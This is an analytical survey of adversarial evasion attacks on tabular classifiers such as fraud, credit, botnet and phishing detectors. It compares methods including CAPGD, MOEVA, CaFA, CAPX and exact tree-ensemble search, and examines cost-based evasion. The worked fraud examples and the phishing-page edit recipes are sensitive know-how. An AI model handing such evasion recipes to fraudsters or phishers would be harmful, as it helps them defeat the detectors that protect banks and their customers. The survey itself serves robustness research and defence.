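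MOEVA needs a great many queries. In the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it ran for 100 generations with 100 new copies in each, so it scored about 10,000 candidates for every record it attacked. A bank can run that many queries on its own model, but a thief can't submit 10,000 payments to get one through. The thief would also need the model's probabilities, which a declined payment doesn't reveal.

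The search may also stop too soon, which makes the model look more robust than it is. One botnet detection model, a type of network called RLN, had a robust accuracy of 94.0% after 100 generations of the search but zero after 1,000.

### A fast attack before a slow one

Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD and MOEVA into the constrained adaptive attack, or CAA. Its logic is short:

```
remaining = records the model classifies correctly
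for attack in [CAPGD, MOEVA]:
    run attack on remaining
    remove each record for which the result
        obeys the rules, stays within budget
        and fools the model
```

Running CAPGD first saves time because many records are easy. CAPGD took between one and nine seconds per run, and MOEVA took between about 50 and 165. If CAPGD deals with most of the records, MOEVA has only the difficult ones left to search. On the credit model TabNet, CAA took 23 seconds, compared with 68 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, so CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA.

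The two attacks also succeed on different records. CAPGD fooled the models on 477 records where MOEVA and a third attack, a search called BF*, both failed, and MOEVA fooled them on 953 where the other two failed. BF* alone succeeded on only five, so leaving it out made little difference. It was also often far slower.

The four tasks were phishing detection, credit scoring, botnet detection and predicting whether intensive-care patients survive. Attacks could move a record a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only records of the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses, and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. On the credit data, they also froze 19 features that the lender controls. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five types of network.

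| Task | Before attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% | 17.5–58.2% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Credit | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.8–55.4% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Botnet | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Patient survival | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% | 13.9–68.8% | 5.3–63.8% |

Simonetto and colleagues report that CAA was the best attack in 17 of the 20 settings, including three botnet settings where it tied with MOEVA. In two other botnet settings no attack had any effect, and on one credit model BF* did slightly better. CAA contains both CAPGD and MOEVA, so it could hardly do worse than either, and the drop in accuracy is more informative than the ranking. Four of the five credit models ended below 8% accuracy, even though the attack had to respect the loan rules and could not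 change the lender's features.

The fifth credit model, STG, kept 53.6% accuracy with an attack budget of 0.5, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. Its accuracy fell to 38.5% with a budget of 1, then rose to 48.9% with a budget of 5. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the attack with a budget of 5 must have missed evasions that were available.

### CaFA's scaled steps and frozen features

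CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, works in three stages. It first mines rules from the data. It then fools the model using TabPGD, a version of PGD, while enforcing only the type and range of each feature. Finally, it uses a solver to restore the relations between features.

TabPGD multiplies PGD's uniform step by Rᵢ, the width of the feature's range:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α Rᵢ · sign(gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss. It limits the change in each ordered feature to εRᵢ. In the main tests ε was 1/30 and α was a hundredth of that. If loan amounts ran from $1,000 to $40,000, the range would be $39,000, so each step would move the amount by $13 and the total change could not exceed $1,300. An interest rate would move by the same fraction of its own, much narrower range.

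TabPGD rounds whole-number features to an integer after each step. For a categorical feature, it sums the gradients of the one-hot columns over all iterations so far and switches to the category with the largest total. A card can therefore change from Visa to Mastercard but can't become a mix of the two. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the record.

The tight budget prevents TabPGD from altering counts with a small range. If a count runs from 0 to 10, one unit is a tenth of its range, three times the permitted change. TabPGD can still alter the length of a web address by a few characters.

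TabPGD limits how far each feature moves but not how many features move. CaFA therefore runs it repeatedly. After each success it gives every feature an importance score,

pᵢ = gᵢ δᵢ / Rᵢ,

where δᵢ is the change that TabPGD made. It freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and tries again, for up to 30 rounds or until the attack no longer works. The score is only a local estimate, so it may freeze a feature that would have become useful later. On phishing data, freezing reduced the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 10. It also left more of the original relations intact: the share of records that fooled the model and obeyed the rules rose from 19.3% to 47.4%, before any solver had touched them.

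### Projection with a solver

In the last stage, CaFA writes the mined rules as one logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Z3 could satisfy the rules by returning the original record, which would undo the attack. CaFA therefore holds most of the altered features fixed and lets Z3 change only a few, starting with those that appear least constrained. CaFA uses a binary search to look for the smallest number of features Z3 needs to change, up to half of them.

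For the impossible loan, CaFA might fix the amount at $9,000 and use Z3 to find a new instalment. An exact formula would allow only $298.93, while the looser mined rules would allow a range. If CaFA let the amount vary instead, Z3 could return it to $10,000. The formula Z3 solves does not include the classifier, so Z3 can't determine which repair would still evade it.

The results for a standard neural network show both the benefit and the loss.

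| Data and stage | Fooled the model | Obeyed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before solver | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Phishing, after solver | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing, before solver | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Bank marketing, after solver | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| Income, before solver | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| Income, after solver | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

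On the bank data, the Z3 solver made half of the invalid records valid, but a third of the records stopped fooling the model. The gain exceeded the loss on all three datasets. Some records remained invalid because Z3 found no solution with half the features held fixed.

The last column is what Ben-Tov and colleagues call the feasible success rate. It accounts for the domain constraints but not for whether an attacker could change the features. By that measure, CaFA beat its best rival on each dataset: MOEVA on phishing (43.5%), PGD followed by the same solver on bank marketing (14.1%) and C-PGD on income (25.4%). A solver alone is not enough. PGD with Z3 reached only 2.3% on phishing because PGD gave the solver records that were too far from valid.

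Ben-Tov and colleagues say that CaFA changes 15–30% of features on average. Their detailed results for the full attack on this network are a little higher, at 25–37% (3.1 of 10 features on phishing, 4.1 of 11 on bank marketing and 3.2 of 13 on income), because the solver has to alter extra features to make the record consistent.

### Projection with a diffusion model

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use a diffusion model in place of a solver. A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from corrupted examples. One trained on genuine loans tends to make an odd record more like those loans.

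Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the record across the decision threshold, and a few denoising steps. After each denoising step it also moves the record in the direction that reduces

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + … + c₆(x)²,

where each c measures how far the record is from satisfying one of six credit rules. The diffusion model keeps the record plausible in general, and the extra move deals with the specific rules. Dogoulis and colleagues compared four attacks on credit data.

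| Attack | Robust accuracy | Mean violation, Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF had the lowest mean violation, but it was still above zero, and a lender's check could reject a record that breaks one rule slightly. The table gives the two measures separately, so it doesn't show how many records both fooled the model and satisfied every rule. CAPGD's very large violation is surprising for an attack that repairs its records. Because Φ squares the errors, a few records with large errors may account for most of it.

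The method needs rules with usable gradients, so it suits formulas better than categories or if-then conditions. It also needs a reasonable starting point. In a separate test on a two-dimensional surface with several valleys, Dogoulis and colleagues found that a distant starting point could lead the method into the wrong valley.

### One change for many records

All these attacks solve a new problem for each record. CAPX, which Nishad and colleagues propose, instead looks for a single change δ that works on many records. It finds the smallest δ that can be added to every record xᵢ in a training set so that each one still obeys the rules and crosses the decision threshold. A criminal could share this δ with others, who could use it without running an attack for each case.

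It handles the rules with an augmented Lagrangian, a more flexible kind of penalty. If v is the amount by which a record breaks a rule, the function that CAPX minimises includes roughly

λv + ½ρv².

Each pairing of a record and a rule has its own λ and ρ. After every step, CAPX raises λ if the record still breaks the rule. At intervals it also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor, up to a cap. Rules that are easy to satisfy therefore keep small weights, while the penalty for breaking harder ones rises steadily. C-PGD has no such adjustment. CAPX also treats fooling the model as a condition with rising weights.

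Nishad and colleagues learned a single change, δ, from up to 400 records, limiting its Euclidean length to 0.4, and then added it to 3,000 new records. The attack succeeded on 58.3% of records in an intrusion-detection dataset and 75.4% in data from networked medical devices, but on only 2.9% of loans. The loan rules may explain the gap. If δ lowers every loan amount by $1,000 and interest is 1% a month, the monthly instalment must fall by $33.21 on a 36-month loan and by $22.24 on a 60-month loan, so no single δ can satisfy the rule for both. A rule that only adds up features is easier to satisfy, because a δ that keeps the total correct for one record also does so for every other record.

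These attacks also started from normal records that the model had classified correctly, and they succeeded when the model labelled those records as anomalies. A fraudster would instead want an anomalous record to be classified as normal.

Nishad and colleagues also tested a version that finds a separate δ for each record. On credit data, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for MOEVA with a small population. With a population ten times as large and more generations, MOEVA succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the new method, but had to score about 200,000 candidates per record.

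### Whether constraints protect a model

Constraints can only remove options from an attacker, so against a perfect attack, a model's robust accuracy is at least as high with constraints as without them. How much higher depends on how many evasions the constraints still allow. A weak attack can miss some of these evasions and make the model look more robust than it is.

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, earlier work on phishing data led by Ryan Sheatsley used Valiant's constraints, reported success rates of at most 60%, and concluded that such constraints make models more robust. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test, their reimplementation of the earlier PGD attack succeeded on 32.4% of records, a better-tuned PGD on 67.1%, and CaFA on 87.6%. The model and the constraints were the same in all three cases, so the lower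 success rates came from weaker attacks.

Constraints do make a difference, since the same attack does much worse under the stricter denial constraints than under Valiant's lax ones.

| Data | CaFA's success under Valiant's constraints | CaFA's success under denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Income | 83.2% | 32.4% |

More than a quarter of the attacks on the bank model succeeded even under the denial constraints, which are strict enough to reject some genuine clients. Similarly, hand-written loan rules did not protect four of the five credit models attacked by CAA. Constraints make evasion harder, sometimes much harder, but these results do not support relying on them as the only defence.

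### Searching a tree ensemble

PGD, CAPGD and TabPGD rely on gradients, so they don't work directly on a tree ensemble, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. MOEVA still works because it only compares outputs. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tried several other methods on two tree ensembles that detect network intrusions: a random forest, which averages the predictions of its trees, and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program.

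The easiest method is to attack a neural network trained on the same task and hope that the altered records also fool the trees. In Zaro's tests they almost never did. A second method, modeled on an attack called SimBA, queries the trees directly. It goes through the features in random order, moves each one up or down by the full budget, and keeps the change if the score falls. This can miss smaller changes that would lower the score. Suppose a model gives lower scores only to payments between $240 and $260, and the budget is $100. Starting from $300, the search tries only $200 and $400.

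An attacker with a copy of the trees can read the cut-offs and avoid that mistake. Zaro's tree-aware search tries a value just below and just above each cut-off within the budget, or a sample of the cut-offs if there are too many. It still changes one feature at a time, so it may miss an evasion that requires two changes together when neither lowers the score alone.

Exact search removes this weakness by turning the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each split gets a variable that is 1 if the record goes left and 0 if it goes right. Each leaf, the end of a path through a tree, gets a variable z that is 1 if the record lands there. The program then requires that:

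- exactly one leaf in each tree has z = 1;
- the splits on the path to that leaf agree with it;
- splits on the same feature agree with each other, so that an amount below $100 is also below $200;
- the leaf values, each multiplied by its z, add up to less than the detection threshold.

A solver either finds a record that meets all these conditions or proves that none exists within the budget. No other attack on trees described here provides such a proof. Linear domain constraints fit into the program directly. The instalment formula also fits if the borrower can't change the rate or the term, because the instalment is then a fixed multiple of the amount.

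The disadvantage is that the program can be too large to solve in time. Zaro's XGBoost model had 300 trees with up to eight levels of splits, and so up to 76,800 leaves. A solver may run out of time on a program of that size without establishing whether the record can be changed to evade the model.

### Robust trees, within limits

Zaro allowed the attacker to alter 42 of 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets it sends, and set each model to flag 1% of harmless traffic. A budget of 0.2 let a typical feature roughly double, and 0.5 let it grow about fivefold. At 0.2, the solver proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of attacks on the random forest and 100.0% (rounded) of those on XGBoost. At 0.5, it proved this for at least 98.8% on the random forest and 99.3% on XGBoost. Across all the runs, the solver found 55 real evasions and left 49 cases undecided.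 At 0.5, white-box PGD cut one neural network's detection rate to 22.0%.

These proofs that no evasion exists are stronger evidence than a failed search. The exact search enforced whole numbers and the order of minimum, mean and maximum values, but not every relation between features. Enforcing the rest would only reduce the attacker's options, so the proofs would still hold. Zaro also tested how such relations affect the gradient and SimBA attacks. Without a repair, most altered records broke at least one relation, for example by giving a data rate that did not match the total and the duration. Recalculating those features after every step did not systematically weaken the attacks.

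The result may still not carry over to fraud. Zaro suggests, but has not verified, that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker cannot control, such as the server's replies. A fraud model that relies on a card's past history might have similar protection, while one that relies on the amount, merchant and time of day would have much less. A bank would have to run the exact search on its own trees to find out how well its model is protected.

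Fraud is also harder to separate from normal behaviour. Zaro's models caught practically every known attack before any alteration, so most attack records probably lay far from the threshold. FraudBench's neural networks had low PR-AUCs on payment data, which means that many frauds scored no higher than genuine payments. A fraud that the model barely catches needs only a small change to avoid detection.

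The intrusion data may also make the models look better than they are. Zaro split the records at random, so nearly identical traffic from one session could appear in both training and testing. When the test records came from later in each recording, detection under the gradient and SimBA attacks at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 99.8% to 98.5% for the random forest and 98.2% for XGBoost. Zaro did not report an exact search for that split. Fraud changes over months rather than days, so a fraud model may face a larger shift.

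Finally, a proof about small changes to a known attack does not cover a different attack. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of training, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unseen family on average and XGBoost detected 40.2%. A thief whose stolen cards stop working can buy gift cards instead of electronics, or take over an account and pay from the victim's own device, rather than adjust the same purchase by a few dollars.

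## What an evasion costs the attacker and what it earns

A perturbation budget limits how far an attack may move a record, but a fraudster cares about how much the change costs and how much the payment that gets through is worth. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that evaluations on tabular data should use these two quantities instead of distance.

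### Cost in place of distance

Attacks on images keep the change small so that a person won't notice it. Kireev and colleagues argue that "noticeable" often has no clear meaning in tabular data, and may not matter where it does. Their example is a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is hard to say whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, would be noticeable. If a thief can get $2,000 past the detector instead of $200, the bank loses more, however obvious the change.

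They therefore give every change a cost c(x, x′), which is zero only if the record stays as it was. A cost-bounded attack looks for a feasible record x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This definition replaces the distance in the standard definition of an adversarial example with a cost, so ε can be a sum of money. Early work on evasion, which predates the research on images, looked for the lowest-cost change that would fool a classifier. Most researchers dropped this approach once images became the main subject.

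Unlike a distance, a cost function can assign a cost to switching between categories and a higher cost to raising a value than to lowering it. It can also treat mutability as a matter of degree. Instead of declaring income mutable or immutable, an evaluation can assign a higher cost to forging a payslip than to entering a false figure on a form. A feature that nobody can change has an infinite cost.

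Some researchers still pursue imperceptibility. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that a simple gradient attack on income data produces records that lie apart from the genuine ones. This matters in practice because a bank may examine a strange record more closely. But that risk can instead be counted as a cost, and Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the attacker's potential gain.

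### Gain minus cost

Two evasions with the same cost can be worth very different amounts. Kireev and colleagues call the attacker's reward the gain, g, and define the utility of an evasion as

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

A utility-bounded attacker uses an evasion only if its utility is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain g(x), the attacker's cost budget is g(x) − τ, which differs from record to record. With a margin of $50, a thief would spend up to $350 to get a $400 payment through, and nothing on a $50 payment.

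In the toy fraud score example, a thief tries to spend $400 from a new device and the bank flags the payment. Suppose passing as a known device costs $60. The score becomes 1.6 + 0 − 2 = −0.4, and the payment goes through. The thief could raise the payment to $499 and still score just below zero.

| Evasion | Distance in rescaled units | Cost | Gain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $249 from the new device | 0.60 | $0 | $249 | $249 |
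| Pay $400 as a known device | 1.00 | $60 | $400 | $340 |
| Pay $499 as a known device | 1.08 | $60 | $499 | $439 |

The $249 payment requires the smallest change and earns the attacker the least. An evaluation with a distance budget of 0.7 would find only this payment, as would a cost-bounded attack with a budget of $50. A utility-bounded attack with a margin of $300 would reject it and find the other two.

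The order of the first two rows depends on the prices, though. On a $400 payment, the known device is the better choice only if it costs less than $151. If the thief resells the goods for half their price, the first two evasions earn almost the same, $124.50 and $140. The thief also pays the $60 whether or not the payment goes through, so if the known device works with probability q, its expected utility is 400q − 60. That is positive once q exceeds 15%, but it beats a guaranteed $249 only if q is above 77%. Kireev and colleagues leave out losses from failed attempts. Their attacker can query the model before committing to anything, and they average utility over successful evasions only.

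Research on other financial crime also weighs the cost of evasion against the gain. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models a money launderer who infers the detection threshold from the accounts that the regulator has frozen. The launderer can then split transfers, change their timing, route them through other accounts or abandon an account for a new one. Each adaptation costs more the further it departs from the launderer's preferred plan, and the launderer weighs that cost against the value of the laundered funds. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) proposes a detector that combines weak signals at the points where many abusive accounts cash out. It argues that the detector's logic could be public, because an attacker who knows it would still have to pay for harmless traffic to dilute the signals. The paper acknowledges that this argument fails against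 an attacker who can afford many scattered cash-out points.

### A search that buys the largest change per dollar

Kireev and colleagues search for cheap evasions by treating the possible records as a network. A link joins two records that differ in one feature and is labelled with the cost of that change. The total cost of an evasion is the sum of the costs of its changes. The search limits continuous features to a grid of values, so it may miss an evasion that lies between two grid points.

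Their attack, Universal Greedy, starts from the original record v and moves to the neighbour t with the highest value of

(s(t) − s(v)) / c(v, t),

where s is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants. It repeats this until the model changes its answer or the money runs out. Suppose a different device type raises the score for "genuine" by 0.05 and costs $0.10, while a different card raises it by 0.40 and costs $20. The device gives 0.5 per dollar and the card 0.02, so the search changes the device first, although the card has eight times the effect.

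Like MOEVA, the search works on tree ensembles but needs the model's score for every candidate.

A greedy search can make a bad early choice and end up with a needlessly expensive evasion. Kireev and colleagues compared it with a search that explores records in order of cost and so always finds the cheapest evasion on the grid. Against the neural network TabNet, the greedy attack's evasions cost only 3% more on average. Across all three types of model they tested, the median excess cost was zero, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum and a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum. One unnecessary $20 card is enough to make a ten-cent evasion about 200 times as expensive. On TabNet, the greedy attack also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD that Kireev and colleagues had adapted to account for costs.

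### Results on payments and home loans

For payments, Kireev and colleagues used the IEEE-CIS data and let the attacker change three features. They priced a change of device type at $0.10, because software can disguise it, and a change of email domain at $0.20, because someone has to register a new address. They priced a change of card type at $20, their estimate of what a card sold for on darknet markets at the time. The attacker gains the full amount of the payment. They attacked logistic regression (which adds up the features with fixed weights), XGBoost and TabNet, and averaged the success rates on correctly classified payments.

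| Limit on the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $10 | 45.3% |
| $30 | 56.6% |
| Must at least break even | 56.2% |
| None | 68.2% |

A budget can be much larger than what the attacker spends. A $10 budget covers a new device type and a new email domain, which together cost 30 cents, but not a card. The first row therefore shows that nearly half of the payments changed class for 30 cents or less. A $30 budget covers all three changes, and adding the card raises the share of payments that changed class by only 11 percentage points.

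The last row is puzzling because all three changes together cost $20.30, so removing a $30 limit gives the attacker nothing new to buy. Without a limit, wider versions of Kireev and colleagues' search succeeded on 56.0% and 56.5% of payments, so about 56% is probably the right figure for an unlimited attacker too.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Close to 100% of the attacks on TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but this is poor evidence that simple models are safer, because that model was right only 62% of the time on a test where a trivial baseline scored 50%.

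In a further test the attacker could also alter the payment amount, but the results for undefended models hardly changed. This is probably because each extra dollar on the payment was set to cost the attacker a dollar, so raising the amount could never be profitable. Someone using a stolen card doesn't bear that cost, and in the toy example raising the payment to $499 was the most profitable choice.

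These evasions meet some of the conditions for feasibility, since they change only features with a plausible price and give each one a value it can take. However, Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent. A thief who buys a card of another type also gets a different card number, issuing bank and payment history, but the attack changes only the type. The bank's model might score a real payment with that card quite differently.

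The home-loan data come from about 300,000 applicants to the lender Home Credit. Kireev and colleagues used 33 features and assumed an attacker could change 28 of them, at prices they describe as hypothetical.

| Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Weekday or hour of the application, email address | $0.10 |
| Phone number | $10 |
| A temporary change to official papers, such as a car's ownership | $100 |
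| A forged document or lasting change of status, such as a fake diploma | $1,000 |
| Income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Credit score from an outside agency | $10,000 a round |

The last price is for credit piggybacking, in which a borrower pays someone with a good credit record to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each round moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from x to x′ then takes log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) rounds, so raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. They don't present this as a realistic model of how agencies calculate scores, but it shows that equal increases can cost much more near the maximum, whereas a distance would treat them the same. It also departs from the usual assumption that borrowers can't change a credit bureau's records.

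The average successful attack on these models had a utility of $400,000 to $600,000, which mostly reflects the size of the loans. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain and tested cost budgets of at most $10,000, so the cost barely reduces the utility. The full amount is a fair measure for a fraudster who disappears with the money, but an applicant who exaggerates their income and intends to repay gains much less.

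A bank that uses this approach has to estimate the attacker's costs. A model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs, so the estimates don't need to be exact as long as they are low enough. Kireev and colleagues call this reliance on estimates the main limitation of the defences they train this way.

### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) assigns costs to edits of phishing pages. It defines a page's minimal evasion cost as the lowest total cost of any set of edits that makes the model classify the page as legitimate. The dataset has 30 features for each of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of which are phishing sites. Each feature is −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it looks legitimate.

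The attacker may only move features upward, which means removing suspicious signs. The price depends on how long a change takes.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Cost of one step | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, login form, security certificate | 1 | Hours to days |
| Domain | Length of registration, listing by Google | 3 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, DNS record, traffic | 4 | Weeks to months |

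Going from −1 to 1 takes two steps and costs twice as much as a single step. Allagan and colleagues base the scale on earlier research that found that most phishing campaigns end within three days, which leaves no time to build a domain's reputation.

An exact shortest-path search finds the minimal cost. It keeps a list of altered records and always runs the model on the lowest-cost one next. If the model still detects phishing, the search adds every record that is one edit away to the list. The first evasion it finds therefore has the lowest cost. The search stops if the total cost reaches 18 units before it finds an evasion.

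Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of model and attacked the same 300 phishing pages on each, all of which every model had detected.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Median evasion cost | Middle half of costs | Edits on the three most-edited features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1–2 | 96.1% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2–3 | 84.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 95.3% | 2 | 2–2 | 89.2% |
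| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2–3 | 81.5% |

Every page had an evasion within the limit. The median cost was 2 units, enough to fully correct one surface feature or half-correct two. On three of the models, 97–98% of pages could evade detection for 4 units or less. An attacker who can only query the model for its verdicts does nearly as well. With 50 queries, a greedy search found evasions at a cost of 2 for a share of pages at most 8 percentage points lower than the exact search did.

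 On gradient boosting, for example, 30% of pages withstood the limited search at that cost, against 22% for the exact one.

For gradient boosting, the three most-edited features were the links, the certificate and the login form. Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2014), in *Predicting phishing websites based on self-structuring neural network*, describe how they coded these features in an earlier version of the data. They coded a page's links as legitimate if fewer than 20% lead to another domain, and as suspicious if 20% to 50% do. They coded the form as legitimate if it sends the visitor's details to the page's own domain, and as phishing if its destination is empty. A page's operator can change the links or the form by editing the page's code.

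Allagan and colleagues attribute the concentration of edits on these features to their low cost, but one of their own tests points to a second cause. They multiplied the cost of surface edits by four, which made each step cost as much as an infrastructure step and more than a domain step. The same three features still received 82% of the edits on the gradient boosting model, evidently in large part because the model gives them so much weight.

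### Closing the cheap routes

One response is to train the model without the features attackers can change at low cost. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features that favours infrastructure but still includes the certificate. The median cost stayed at 2, and in at least 97% of cases the lowest-cost evasion began with the certificate. A set of seven surface features did worse, with a median cost of 1.

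Under a stricter cost schedule, no attacker can make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate. With all 30 features, this made almost no difference because the low-cost changes were still available. With the eight features, 17–19% of pages could not evade the three tree ensembles, but every page could still evade logistic regression. The pages that could not evade had certificates that already looked legitimate, so the attacker had no low-cost change left to make. For pages that could still evade, the median cost remained 2.

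The gain came with a loss of accuracy. With the eight features, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, so its error rate more than doubled. Allagan and colleagues report no results for the other seven features without the certificate, the natural next test. Their closest test assigned changing the certificate the same cost as changing the domain. That raised the median to 3 with the eight features but left it at 2 with all 30, where the attacker could use the links or the form instead.

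### What the cost-floor proposition proves

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on "feature economics rather than model complexity", and support this with a proposition. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest single edit, and suppose that a share α of the detected phishing pages can evade the model with one edit at that cost. Then at least a share α of the detected pages have a minimal evasion cost of at most c_min, so the median is also at most c_min if α is at least one half.

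This is true, but it follows directly from the definition of minimal evasion cost, and α depends on the classifier. If a model ignores the links, the certificate and the form, the attacker can edit all three at the same low prices as before without changing the model's output. Such a model may well be less accurate, but the proposition doesn't rule it out. The result therefore leaves open whether another model could do better with the same features and prices.

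With all 30 features, Allagan and colleagues put α at 31%. This is below one half, so the proposition can't explain why the median is 2. The 31% figure also can't be right for every model, because fewer than a quarter of evasions cost 1 unit on three of the four models. On the fourth, logistic regression, at least a quarter do. With only the seven surface features, α is 62%, so the proposition does determine the median, which is 1.

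A more modest explanation for the matching medians is that all four models were trained on the same pages, and none was trained to resist evasion, so they rely on much the same features. Most evasions also cost 1, 2 or 3 units, and medians can easily match on such a coarse scale.

### Old data and assumed units

The websites are more than a decade old. Mohammad and McCluskey (2015) collected them mainly from two phishing archives and Google searches, and released the data as *Phishing Websites* in March 2015. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the features omit signals newer detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. The certificate feature is especially outdated because most sites, legitimate or not, now use HTTPS.

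The price of changing the certificate feature is also uncertain. Allagan and colleagues treat the change as cheap because anyone can get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt within a day. However, the 2014 coding counts a certificate as fully legitimate only if it comes from a trusted issuer, and its examples are commercial firms such as VeriSign and GoDaddy. A free certificate might have received only the neutral value.

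Describing the features as three-valued is also slightly wrong, because 22 of the 30 features in *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016) take only two values. The search can set nearly all of these 22 to 0, a value they never take in the data. This probably matters little for the main result, since the features for links, the certificate and the form do have three values.

The accuracy figures may be too high because Allagan and colleagues split the sites into training and test sets at random. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of phishing pages, warns that random splits can leak information from one set to the other.

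The cost units are assumptions too. One unit stands for a change that takes up to a day and four units for one that takes several weeks, so they don't convert into days or dollars. Doubling or halving the infrastructure costs didn't move the median, but doubling the surface costs doubled it. Adding the costs together also assumes that each change is a separate effort, but an attacker who takes over an established website gets its age, DNS record and traffic at once.

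## Phishing detectors: laboratory evasions and what phishers do

The study that priced edits to phishing pages altered rows in a table without rebuilding the websites behind them. Other researchers have altered real pages, and some have tested detectors that browser makers and security companies use. Phishing suits this kind of test better than card fraud because the attacker builds the whole object that the classifier examines.

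### What a phisher can change

A phisher writes the page's code, picks its address and host, and decides when each part appears on the screen. But they can't give a new domain a long history or keep a page off the blocklists once somebody reports it.

An altered phishing page must still look enough like the real bank or shop that a visitor types in a password, and it must still collect that password. Very different HTML can produce the same image on screen, so if a detector analyzes the code, a phisher can often change the detector's input without changing what the visitor sees. A detector that analyzes a screenshot is harder to fool this way because a change that affects the model may also make the visitor suspicious.

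A phisher also has little reason to put much effort into any single page. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) points out that most phishing attempts fail anyway. An evasion only gets the page in front of a visitor, who may not enter anything, and it becomes useless once the page is blocklisted.

### Eleven live pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn CaFA's output into working websites. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. Their own neural network had detected all 11. For each page they computed an altered row of features, then edited the address and HTML by hand, using the row as a guide. The best versions of the attack got six of the 11 pages (about 55%) past the network. The altered pages looked the same as before.

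Six successes out of 11 give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. The attack also had full access to the model, which used only ten features. Some of the other recipes were impossible to carry out, and some produced pages that the network still detected.

Plain PGD did worse in the test, partly because its output could require an address with a fractional number of characters. Enforcing the type and range of each feature removed such errors. Changing few features also helped the attack, because editing only a page's links is simpler than altering several pieces of code that may depend on one another. The small perturbation budget limited changes to an address to a few characters, whereas a drastic change might have required a new domain.

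The mined constraints worked no better than just keeping the number of changed features small. They have gaps on links, so a row altered to satisfy them could still describe a page that nobody could build. The test covered so few pages that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it is the only direct check of CaFA's mined constraints against real objects, and it gives no reason to assume that a row satisfying them describes a page someone could put online.

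### Cheap guesses and inside access

Apruzzese and colleagues compare attacks by the place where the attacker makes the change.

| Place of the change | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The website | Control of the phishing page | Shortening the address |
| Feature extraction | Write access to the software that turns pages into rows | Recording a 40-character address as 20 characters long |
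| The model's input | Write access after all validity checks | Recording an address length of zero |

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this makes older research on altered rows relevant again. An attacker who can write directly to the row avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem of finding a page that matches it. That is correct, but such a phisher is unusual. Their example is someone who has compromised the device on which the detector runs. That attacker could probably switch the detector off, or record the victim's passwords without any phishing page. They accept that attacks from inside take far more resources and are less likely, and they focus mainly on the attacks that take the fewest.

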